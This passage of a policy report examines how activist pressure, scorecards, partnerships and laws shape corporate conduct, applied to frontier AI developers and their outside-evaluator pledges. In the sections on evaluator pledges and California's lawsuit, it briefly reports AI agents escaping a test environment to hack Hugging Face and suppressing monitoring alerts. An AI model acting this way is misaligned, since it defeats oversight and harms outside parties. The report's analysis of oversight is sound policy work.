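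The researchers expected poorly rated firms to respond most, especially those that could improve cheaply or had most to gain. Poorly rated firms did cut their toxic emissions more than other firms. Chicago Booth's *One Way to Tame Polluters* also reports that poorly rated firms improved more than well-rated and unrated ones. The research it describes found that unrated companies cut their emissions as more of their peers were rated, but only in highly regulated industries. Their managers may have expected to be rated next. Scorecards may therefore need strong regulation to influence the companies they leave out.

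A good rating can lead a company to do less of what it was praised for. *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022), by Ben Lewis and Chad Carlos, describes ratings of corporate charity from the early 1990s. The rating agency KLD called a company generous if it gave away at least 1.5 percent of its pretax profits, hoping that the others would try to catch up. The others did not respond, and the companies rated generous cut their giving by about a quarter, from above 2 percent of profits to about 1.5 percent.

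Lewis and Carlos suspect that managers feared extra scrutiny and being seen as wasting shareholders' money. Analysts and large investors later marked down firms with good ratings. Generous companies had given more than others for years before the ratings, so the fall in giving was not just a return to normal after one unusually generous year.

The averages don't rule out another explanation. The praised companies ended up close to the 1.5 percent line, so some may have learned from the rating how little they needed to give to count as generous. The two explanations call for different remedies. An outside group could avoid the problem of a single pass mark by rewarding each extra step, as Greenpeace tried to do with its ten-point scale. It could do much less about investors who regard the praised conduct as waste.

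Either way, the study is the best evidence that praise itself can deter companies from the conduct being praised. It looked at charity, which many investors thought was none of a company's business, so the effect may be weaker where investors see the conduct as good management. Chatterji and Toffel's result suggests that a scorecard does more by embarrassing laggards than by honouring leaders.

Scorecards do little to solve the hold-up problem. A company can use its rank to defend itself only on the subjects the ranking covers. Greenpeace stated in its guide that it did not rank companies on labour standards, so an electronics company could come first and still face a campaign over working conditions in its factories. Other groups can also use a public ranking to see which companies have just fallen behind on their commitments.

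### Praise and certification

Activists could reward adopters far more than they do. Baron and Diermeier cite a history of boycotts that found many more attacks on companies than endorsements, and activists seldom demonstrate in favour of a company. As their model assumes, it takes more resources to give a company useful praise than to harm it. Rainforest Action Network also doubts that other firms would improve in the hope of being praised.

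They also argue that a reward raises the profits of the company that gets it, which makes its industry more attractive to investors, while a threat lowers profits and so shrinks the industry. Activists who want less logging or oil drilling therefore have little wish to make the cleanest logger or driller richer. Activists who object only to how a company makes something, such as coffee, can reward companies more freely.

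The Fair Trade movement certifies coffee that meets environmental and human rights standards, so that shoppers can reward the companies selling it by paying more. Customers rather than campaigners fund this reward, but campaigners still had to press companies to take part. Global Exchange targeted Starbucks, which resisted because it doubted the quality of the coffee, and Oxfam America targeted Dunkin' Donuts and Procter & Gamble. One critic predicted in 2004 that the effect would be trivial because people dislike spending more money. Campaigners would have needed fewer threats if companies had expected the seal to increase their sales.

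A seal is also easy to copy. With help from several nonprofits, the timber industry set up the Sustainable Forestry Initiative to rival the Forest Stewardship Council, the label that activists supported. Clothing companies worked with moderate groups to create the Fair Labor Association while more radical, union-backed groups were campaigning against sweatshops. A shopper who sees two labels may not know which is stricter, and a company that chose the stricter one then gains little from it. The rival label may still have been better than no label.

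Campaigners can also reward companies with praise that costs almost nothing. When Lagardère Travel Retail, which runs more than 4,900 shops in airports and stations, finished moving to cage-free eggs, the Open Wing Alliance (2026) praised the company by name in a press release. Lagardère had disclosed that only 62 percent of its supply in Asia was physically cage-free, with the rest covered by credits that pay for cage-free production elsewhere. The group could have criticized the 62 percent as a shortfall, but it praised the company's transparency, which made it easier for the next company to be as frank. It is unclear how much a trade-press mention of this kind is worth to a company.

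Praising adopters may also work better when activists are criticising other firms. Colorado State University's *Research identifies tactics for successful activist campaigns* summarises work by Theodore Waldron, Gideon Markman and colleagues on campaigns by Greenpeace, People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals and others. Activists first argue that an industry's usual practice is unacceptable, then blame particular firms, then increase the pressure. Praising early adopters and describing the commercial benefits was most effective in the second stage, when the targeted firm has to explain why it can't do what a competitor has already done.

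The same researchers found that campaigns failed when activists kept changing their message or were too aggressive or too passive. They also found that firms that had dealt with activists before and adapted their practices were harder to influence, which goes against the fear that a company that concedes once becomes an easy target. Activists tend to play down their failures, so the researchers had much less evidence about failed campaigns than about successful ones.

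A seal can reduce the hold-up problem if several groups accept the same standard, because none of them can then easily claim that a certified company has done nothing. This protection is limited to the issue the seal covers and lasts only while the groups agree. Praise from one group protects a company even less, since another group may see it as a sign that the first was too easily satisfied.

### Harsh groups and friendly groups

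Activists who threaten companies and activists who work with them can help each other without coordinating, which sociologists call the radical flank effect. Baron and colleagues distinguish two forms. In one, the threat from a radical group lets a moderate group get more out of a company, because the company has more to lose by turning the moderate group away. In the other, the radical group makes the moderate group look more reasonable by comparison.

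Several companies have sought partnerships with moderate advocacy groups, partly for protection from more confrontational ones. McDonald's began working with the Environmental Defense Fund in 1990, and the partnership eliminated 30 percent of the company's waste, according to Odziemkowska's *Friend or foe?*. Wal-Mart followed in 2005, and the fund opened an office in the company's Arkansas home town two years later. According to Baron and colleagues, Wal-Mart gained expertise, a better reputation and some protection from more confrontational groups.

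Their online game about internet privacy measured how strong the first form can be. Firms offered more for the cooperative group's endorsement when the confrontational group posed a bigger threat. Players then moved money from the cooperative group to the confrontational one to strengthen the threat, and they moved more when both groups cared about their combined results than when each cared only about its own. What players thought of the groups had little effect on how hard the firms competed, so the results support bargaining power more than the idea that radicals make moderates look appealing.

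Real donors can do much the same. In 2013 the Tides Foundation, which collects donations and passes them on to activist groups, gave $97,000 to Rainforest Action Network and more than $100,000 each to Greenpeace and the Environmental Defense Fund. These grants show that one donor can fund both threats and cooperation, but not that the foundation meant to pair them.

In the game, a company with a moderate partner was safe, but this isn't always so in practice. The office supplies chain Staples stopped buying from Asia Pulp & Paper, which activists had accused of clearing Indonesian forests. It resumed buying after the supplier pledged to protect forests, and agreed to work with Greenpeace to monitor the pledge. Rainforest Action Network still criticised Staples, urged shoppers to write to its chief executive and protested at its stores. The pressure may have given Greenpeace more leverage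 with Staples, but it fell on a company that had done more than a retailer that never stopped buying.

*Ripple effects* (Odziemkowska and McDonnell, 2024) provides the best evidence on whether Staples was typical. It covers conflicts and partnerships between 136 environmental groups and 600 American firms. Firms that are easy to get along with may both find partners and avoid protests, which would make partnership look protective when it isn't. The researchers therefore used differences in firms' and groups' willingness to collaborate that were unrelated to how much conflict they faced.

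They found that a partnership reduced protests, boycotts and lawsuits from groups other than the partner, as well as criticism from the media and others. This happened only when the partner was well connected among other groups, and so could pass on good reports of the company, or when it had a record of confrontation, because an endorsement from a group that usually attacks companies is harder to dismiss.

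This is the only research here that directly tests the hardest part of the hold-up problem, and the result is encouraging. A group can't promise that others will leave an adopter alone, but other groups do seem to notice whom it works with. This also gives a company that wants protection a reason to choose a demanding partner over an obliging one.

The study measures conflict, though, and a company that faces less conflict has not necessarily behaved better. If other groups trust a partner's judgment and the partner becomes too friendly with the company, the company could escape criticism it deserves. These firms were also protected by their partnership with a particular group, and a board committee or published report would not come with a group to vouch for it.

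Moderate and radical groups also need to remain distinct for this to work. Companies on GreenBiz's survey panel rated the Environmental Defense Fund, the Nature Conservancy and the World Wildlife Fund as the most trusted and influential groups. GreenBiz placed Rainforest Action Network in a category called "The Uninvited", although its credibility was average. Greenpeace tries to confront and cooperate with companies at the same time, and Baron and colleagues doubt that this works any better than leaving each job to a separate group.

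### Groups that seek attention and groups that seek influence

Whether an adopter can trust activists may depend on how established the activists are. In *NGO Activism*, Fioretti, Saint-Jean and Smith (2026) studied about 2,500 campaigns by international nonprofits against American firms. They compared the start of each campaign with the date of the firm's annual shareholder meeting, because a group that wants to change the vote has to act before the meeting, while a group that wants publicity does best to act on the day of the meeting.

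Campaigns were five to six times as likely to begin in the week of the shareholder meeting as at other times. Groups tended to choose that week for their first campaigns, which brought news coverage, internet searches and donations, and made shareholders more likely to file a related proposal the next year. These campaigns had little effect on that year's votes or on the firm's conduct. More experienced groups moved their campaigns into the months before the meeting. Support for social and environmental proposals then rose, and the firms' scores on social and environmental performance later improved.

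Fioretti and colleagues explain the change with a model in which a group has to build both public awareness and credibility. Let a campaign on the day of the meeting have a visibility of 1 and an early campaign a lower visibility v. The group gains α for each unit of visibility and B for each unit of influence over the vote. Campaigns on the day have no influence, because most shareholders have already voted. An early campaign by a credible group has influence Γ, which grows as more shareholders know about the issue, and an early campaign by a weak group has none. Shareholders believe with probability π that the group is credible. If the group considers only the current year, it should campaign early when

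πBΓ > α(1 − v).

Suppose α is 1, v is 0.4, B is 2 and Γ is 0.6. A group that goes early loses 0.6 in exposure and gains 1.2π in influence, so it switches to going early once π passes 0.5. A group that also considers later years will switch at a lower π, because a successful early campaign shows shareholders that it can get results.

Groups that become established could also be better at everything, or might choose easier companies. The researchers found that the kinds of firm a group targeted did not change systematically as it gained experience. They also used the Fashion Transparency Index, a yearly scorecard of clothing companies. It comes out around the anniversary of the 2013 collapse of the Rana Plaza garment factory building in Bangladesh, so its timing is unrelated to any firm's annual meeting. Firms whose meetings fell at different distances from that date showed effects similar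 to those in the full data. A scorecard therefore seems to have more effect when it comes out before shareholders vote than when it comes out on the day of the vote.

Campaigns also had the most influence on firms whose ownership was neither very concentrated nor very scattered. A few large owners can act without help, and thousands of tiny ones have little reason to act, so activists are most useful to shareholders in between, who need someone to coordinate them.

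Adopters can more easily reach agreements with established groups, which gain little from another day of publicity, depend on their credibility, and tend to approach a company while there is still time to negotiate. New groups keep appearing, and they need attention and are not party to agreements that older groups made. There is no evidence in this research that new groups prefer to attack adopters, and there is some evidence against it, since groups of different ages chose similar firms. But a company that has settled with the well-known groups in its field can still expect new groups at its next annual meeting.

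## Which of these methods could work on frontier AI developers?

Campaigns in other industries worked best when a group could check that a company had kept its promise and then move on to a competitor that feared the same treatment. Both steps are harder with frontier AI developers.

### How AI developers differ from shops and timber companies

There are very few frontier AI developers. About half a dozen matter most, and Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* argues that two American ones, Anthropic and OpenAI, are so far ahead that the others will struggle to catch up. A small group of activists could therefore watch every important company, which nobody could do with retailers. But the activists would soon run out of similar competitors to move on to.

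Some laggards also have little to fear from public pressure. Several Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run the models. A boycott can't take much revenue from a free download, and the developer can't recall it after a campaign succeeds. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the most used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models, came from the Chinese company MiniMax. Rainforest Action Network got around a similar problem by pressing the customers of timber companies that had no public face. The equivalents here would be cloud companies that host the models and businesses that build on them, but neither can control copies that people have already downloaded.

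It is also hard to tell when a developer has done enough. Whether a hen is in a cage is easy to check, but Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn from a test how a model will behave outside it. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, said of testing whole systems of AI agents, "It's a mess." Campaigners can check whether a company has a framework, a system card or an outside evaluator much more easily than whether its models are safe. They will therefore tend to demand structures, which a company can adopt without becoming much safer.

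Critics of frontier AI companies are less united than the egg campaigners, so a company can't settle with all of them at once. PauseAI and Ban RSI want different things, and the developers who complained about the hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5 wanted fewer restrictions.

Finally, a developer that concedes may fall behind its competitors. In Baron and Diermeier's model, with the other parameters set to 1, an activist's best demand of a firm with a 0.6 probability of being responsive is an improvement of 1.25. If fear of falling behind doubled the firm's cost per unit of improvement, the best demand would shrink to 0.31 and the activist's gain would fall from 0.38 to 0.09. The campaign would harm the firm less, but it would also achieve very little. A campaigner would therefore gain more from reducing the competitive disadvantage of conceding than from a louder protest.

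### Can customers, recruits and investors reward safer developers?

The largest test of customer pressure came in early 2026, when a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. The campaign grew at the end of February, after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for refusing a military contract on ethical grounds and OpenAI took the contract within hours. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* (2026) reports that Americans' uninstalls of the ChatGPT app jumped by 295 percent on 28 February, based on findings from the market research firm Sensor Tower. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* (2026) reports that downloads fell by 13 percent and one-star reviews rose by 775 percent in a day.

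Many of those users probably went to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, which became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store that weekend. But nobody seems to have tracked individual users, and Claude had already made most of its climb up the rankings. Fortune (2026) reported that the app ranked 42nd before Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements mocking OpenAI for putting advertising in ChatGPT, and had stayed in the top ten since. In Google's store, Claude was still fifth on the Monday, and ChatGPT was second.

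The size of the boycott is uncertain too. In February the campaign claimed 700,000 pledges to cancel, a figure that Tom's Guide could not verify (*700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT*, 2026), and it later claimed 2.5 million signatures. If all 700,000 people had been paying $20 a month and had cancelled, OpenAI would have lost $168 million a year. That would be a lot of money for most companies, but AI developers are funded largely by investment. AI companies in California attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The lost revenue would be about a thousandth of the investment linked to those two companies.

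It is also unclear what the switchers were rewarding. Besides the contract, they cited a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a political committee supporting President Trump. They were responding to an open refusal and to party politics, and there is little sign that anyone left because Anthropic had a better safety framework. A company could reasonably conclude that customers reward a public stand, but it would not learn whether they reward a safety committee or a candid risk report.

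Public buyers could offer a larger and steadier reward by making a safety framework a condition of their contracts. The Pentagon, the most important public buyer here, did the reverse when it punished a company for refusing to lift limits on military use. The Pentagon was not objecting to safety testing, but a manager weighing how principles affect sales may not draw that distinction.

Job applicants may have more influence than customers, because good researchers are scarce. Amodei says that when a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this part of a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and market forces push its competitors to copy it.

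This reward takes less effort than any other described, since it needs only one email from a recruit who has already made a decision. In Baron and Diermeier's model, the activist raises its demand to match whatever reward it offers. A recruit demands nothing further, so the reward adds to the value of adopting the practice. But the evidence that this works is the word of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has a strong interest in believing it. Mowshowitz points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite a practice because they think it will please the company, which would give other employers a false idea of its importance. Amodei concedes that the method works best for the company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

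Investors could do the most, but there is less reason to expect them to. Lewis and Carlos found that analysts and large investors marked down companies that received good ratings for their charity. Some investors may see a safety framework as protection against lawsuits and others as a promise to give up revenue. Anyone who wants investors to reward a framework would have to show them that it prevents losses.

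### Promises that depend on competitors

A promise that takes effect only if competitors make it too should cost a developer much less, because the company gives up no ground to them. Trazzi's demand for a joint pause has this form. So does part of the plan in Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published in September. Its three steps are:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators continuing access to its systems, like that of an employee.
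2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

Only the last two steps depend on others. Anthropic committed to the evaluators regardless of what its competitors did, and asked governments to require the same of those competitors.

The steps belong together because a conditional promise works only if each company can see whether the others are keeping it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's view that voluntary standards "will go better with the verifiability provided by permanent embedded evaluators." Evaluators inside each company could check compliance as arms control inspectors do, if they can report what they find.

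Employees had asked for something similar in July. Their statement called on Washington to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing development, but it did not ask any company to slow down yet (Fortune, 2026). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they wanted the option of slowing later.

One refusal can cancel a conditional promise. If each of six developers independently had a 0.8 probability of joining a pause, all six would join only 26 percent of the time. If the promise took effect once the two leading developers agreed, the chance would be 64 percent, but the other four could then use the pause to catch up. A campaign group that asks for a conditional promise should therefore say which companies must agree, instead of leaving the condition as "if everyone else does."

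Governments can also refuse. Alberto reports that Trump rejected a slowdown, and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI. Agreements between competitors to slow down may also break competition law, and Amodei writes that some would need government support. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk endorsed the essay but said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public.

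### What became of the evaluator pledges

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. He was under pressure because in July OpenAI's agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At the end of September, six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI's owner, SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

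Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from the nonprofit METR had begun work there. The team's six members have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published, for fear of leaking trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

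OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, the safety research groups Apollo Research and Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models. The table compares the arrangements.

| Developer and evaluator | What the evaluator examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices, with continuing access | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
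| Anthropic, SecureBio | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report | Needs approval to publish |
| OpenAI, METR | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR proposed |
| OpenAI, Apollo | Whether models could work secretly against their developer, over four months | Can publish what staff say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it separately |
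| OpenAI, Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, over six weeks | Cannot publish results on models used only inside the company |
| OpenAI, Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Critics immediately compared OpenAI's programme with Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal messages. Mother Jones objected in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessing team. OpenAI answered that nobody has yet set standards for such work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and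 that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list.

The companies' terms differ less than the word "independent" might suggest. Anthropic also chooses its evaluators, and it gives most of them much less than it gives METR. Apollo can say publicly when OpenAI refuses to confirm something, and OpenAI may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. The important difference is the evaluators' purpose. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of OpenAI's four projects checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. Amodei had put that first in his list of the evaluators' tasks. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed said that the arrangement made it easy to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, had asked colleagues why they were negotiating over small improvements in access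 when Altman had already promised much more.

Just over two months after Altman made his pledge, OpenAI agreed to let in four outside teams that it might otherwise have kept out, although the hacking incident and the accord may have influenced that decision as much as Anthropic's example did. This was much less than Altman had promised. According to Alberto, Altman was the only other company head who committed to evaluators in reply to the essay, while Musk and Hassabis only expressed support. OpenAI was then criticised for falling short of a commitment that the companies offering only support had never made.

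That looks like the incentive this report is about. Mowshowitz's response suggests how critics can weaken it. He wrote that people should be glad the programme exists, since no one was forcing OpenAI to do it, and should also make clear that it doesn't meet the commitment. He called the four assessors good choices and the projects worthwhile, and criticised only the gap between the commitment and the programme.

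Anthropic's greater openness had consequences too. In early November METR published an assessment of how far Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own research. NPR reports that the assessment raised concern about how close leading companies were to recursive self-improvement and led to calls for new regulation. Ban RSI held its rally at Anthropic two weeks later, though its organisers had enough reasons to do so without the report. If a company had been using AI in the same way with no evaluator inside, this evidence about it would not have been published.

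The White House accord may spread safety structures more evenly among developers. On 3 December officials and the six signatories agreed that each company would hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Meta and SpaceX face the same dates as Anthropic, so no company is singled out for having gone first. But the accord is voluntary, and one milestone is only that companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Mistral are not part of the accord.

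### Laws that set a minimum

A law can require every developer to publish a safety framework, which no campaign can do. Having one would then no longer be a sign to activists that a company gives in to pressure. A company that already has one would also gain, because its competitors would have to pay for one too. The Decoder reports that Anthropic backed transparency bills in California, New York and Illinois, though the company says they are no longer enough. The effect on competitors may be part of the reason it backed them.

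California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about serious incidents. It also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Illinois' SB 315 provides for outside audits from 2028, which would check what the companies say about themselves.

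These laws have gaps that benefit laggards. Their provisions apply to developers with annual revenue of $500 million or more. This threshold is meant to spare small companies, though Lawfare notes that startups dispute that it does. A developer below the threshold can release a dangerous model under lighter duties or none. A state would also struggle to enforce its rules against a company in China whose only presence in California is a model file that people download.

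The European Union combines legal duties with rewards for signing a voluntary code. Its AI Act applies to every company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, with added safety duties for the most capable models. The code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. The European Commission offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and the Act requires the Commission to consider commitments under the code when it sets a fine. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

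Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that refuses still has the same legal duties, must show by some other means that it meets them, and can expect more requests for information. Of the arrangements discussed here, only this one openly promises companies that sign an easier time than those that refuse. Whether it works depends on the Commission examining refusers more closely. If signatories' detailed safety reports gave officials more to question than refusers' short answers did, companies would have an incentive not to sign.

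Amodei's second essay, by contrast, proposes that a federal law should be a floor that states can exceed, and that a company that obeys it should remain liable for harm it causes through carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. These rules would help victims and keep companies from treating the legal minimum as all they need to do, but they would also give up legal protection, the most valuable reward a legislature could offer adopters.

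### Do penalties reward vague frameworks?

Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The law lists the subjects a framework must cover, such as the thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the security of model weights, but largely lets the company decide how strict to be. A company can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less.

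To apply the earlier comparison between a promise's value and the criticism for loosening it, suppose a strict framework is worth 10 to a company and has a 25 percent chance of proving unworkable. A vague one is worth 4 and has a 2 percent chance. Breaking or loosening either framework costs the company 30 in fines, lawsuits and bad publicity.

| | Value | Expected penalty | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
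| Strict framework | 10 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Vague framework | 4 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| No framework, where the law allows it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The company chooses the vague framework. A law that only requires a framework wouldn't change that choice, since the company would have published one anyway. If the penalty were below about 26, the company would choose the strict framework. At a penalty of 15, the strict framework would be worth 6.25 and the vague one 3.7. So a law could encourage strict promises by treating a company that announces a change in advance, with its reasons, more leniently than one that breaks its word in secret.

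The fine itself probably has little effect, since one million dollars is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company above the $500 million revenue threshold, and far less for the leaders. An official finding matters more because it could bring publicity and other lawsuits. Anthropic loosened its policy in February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, but Karnofsky had begun pushing for the rewrite about seven months before the bill became law. The timing fits the theory but is only weak evidence for it.

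California's suit against OpenAI is a better guide to how much a promise can cost. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it on 16 November, the same day OpenAI announced its assessors. He asked the court to order changes and to make OpenAI give up profits from its risky practices, which could be far more than $1 million. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes claims based on public nuisance and unfair competition law. Bonta argues that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive.

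He also uses the company's own disclosures. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the suit cites OpenAI's report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and its later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. It also cites nearly a decade of OpenAI's warnings about AI cyberattacks, which help show that the company knew of the danger. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the state seemed to be singling out one company for a problem that all the large developers have found.

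The part of the case about deceptive promises gives other developers a reason to say less, as Kasky's suit did for Nike. The nuisance claim, however, concerns what OpenAI did with dangerous models in a poorly secured test environment, so a company that had promised and published nothing could face the same claim. Liability for conduct therefore doesn't favour vague frameworks, although it can still discourage a company from writing down what it knows. The suit also includes a complaint about OpenAI's lack of transparency, so silence would not have been safe.

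Audits could weaken or strengthen the incentive to write vague safety frameworks. A company with a vague framework will easily pass an audit that checks only whether it followed that framework. An auditor who checks the company against a common standard, as the European code allows, can conclude that the framework itself is too weak. The Illinois audits will reduce the incentive to be vague only to the extent that they apply a common standard.

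### A worked design for a campaign group

Suppose a group wants developers to build better safety structures and doesn't want to punish the ones that already have them. It could begin by publishing a minimum that applies to every developer, including those that have promised nothing. Each item should be something an outsider can check:

- a framework that names the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do on finding each one
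- a system card on the day a model reaches the public
- an outside evaluator who can publish without approval, subject only to redactions that the evaluator can challenge openly
- a public report of any serious incident within a fixed time
- a published explanation before any commitment is loosened

A framework would count only if a reader could tell what would violate it, as with a promise to publish a risk report every six months, but not with "We will take appropriate precautions." This would prevent a company from meeting the minimum with a document that commits it to nothing. Anthropic has agreed to roughly the third item with METR, so at least one developer has shown that it is possible.

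The group would then divide its effort in proportion to how far each company falls below the minimum. If six developers lack 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 5 of the items, and the group has 100 weeks of staff time a year, it would spend about 8 weeks on each missing item. The worst company would get 42 weeks of pressure and the best would get none. If the worst company then adopted three of the items, its share would fall to 22 weeks, and the share of the company that lacks three would rise from 25 to 33. Each developer can see that adopting items reduces the pressure on it, and that if it still lacks items and doesn't adopt them, the pressure will grow as others improve.

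This differs from attacking whichever company is worst, which only pushes that company to overtake the next one and puts little pressure on the others. It also differs from the AI Safety Index, which grades companies on a wider range of issues and relies on experts' judgment, so a company can't be sure what will raise its grade.

If a company meets the minimum, the group would criticise it only for breaking promises. The group would quote the promise, describe what the company did instead and say what would settle the matter, much as PauseAI did with Google. Under this rule, a company that openly loosens a commitment and gives its reasons has not broken a promise, although it would lose a point if the change took it below the minimum. Karnofsky would probably prefer this to the reaction he met. People who relied on Anthropic's pledge to pause might think the rule far too forgiving, and it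 does leave a company free to withdraw any promise above the minimum.

Finally, the group would state when it will stop pressuring a company. It might promise not to campaign for two years against any company that meets every item, and to give a year's notice before raising the minimum for everyone. The notice would address the problem Citigroup faced when it agreed to one set of demands and the same group later returned with another.

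The truce would bind only the groups that joined it. In the earlier example of five groups, if two joined, a company's yearly chance of facing a campaign would fall from 41 percent to 27 percent. Stop AI and Ban RSI could not honestly join, because no framework would satisfy them. The truce would therefore protect a developer more if its main critics want better safeguards than if they want it to close.

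Another difficulty is that the companies furthest below the minimum may be in Hangzhou or Beijing, where a San Francisco group has almost no influence. Spending 42 weeks on them would waste most of the year. The group could instead press the American cloud companies and businesses that use those companies' models, or weight its effort by what it can achieve. Weighting would bring back part of the original problem, because the companies the group can influence are mostly the ones with safety structures. The group should at least publish the weights, so that a company can see that its location or customers, not its safety committee, raised its share of the group's effort.

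### When the adopter is also the most dangerous developer

The design assumes that a company which falls short of the minimum is more dangerous than one which meets it, but that may be false. Suppose the leading developer has a 10 percent chance of building a model that could cause a catastrophe, and its safeguards would fail 20 percent of the time. Its risk of causing a catastrophe is then 2 percent. A laggard's safeguards would fail 80 percent of the time, but it has only a 1 percent chance of building such a model, so its risk is 0.8 percent. The group would spend its year on the laggard, although the leader is two and a half times as dangerous.

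One answer is to raise the minimum standard as a company's models become more capable. Any developer might need a system card, while one whose models do a large share of its own research might also need an evaluator with employee-like access and a limit on how fast that share grows. The leading developer could then fall below its minimum and attract pressure. It could escape that pressure by meeting the higher standard or slowing down, but not by abolishing its safety structures, because the minimum would depend on what its models can do.

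But outsiders often depend on a company to learn what its models can do. METR could assess how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research because Anthropic let it in. If that assessment raised the minimum for Anthropic while a competitor with similar unreleased models kept its evaluators out, the group would be penalising candour again. To avoid this, the group could assume that any developer without an outside evaluator is as advanced as the most advanced one that has one. This would be unfair to some companies and absurd for a small one far behind, so the group would need to limit it to companies whose released models or computing power put them near the leaders. For those companies, letting in an evaluator could only lower the standard they face.

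The other difficulty can't be fixed this way. The design requires the group to believe that some set of safeguards would be enough for now. Mowshowitz thinks that even the top of Amodei's "Race to the Top" is woefully inadequate, and many of the protesters outside Anthropic think that nobody should build these systems at all. For someone with that view, the most capable developer remains the right target however many structures it adopts, and a promise to leave it alone would be either insincere or a mistake. Such a group can still avoid encouraging companies to drop their safeguards by saying plainly that it is campaigning against the race, making the same demand of OpenAI and Google, and never citing a safety framework as its reason for choosing a target. But it can't offer Anthropic any reason for having built safeguards beyond their own value.
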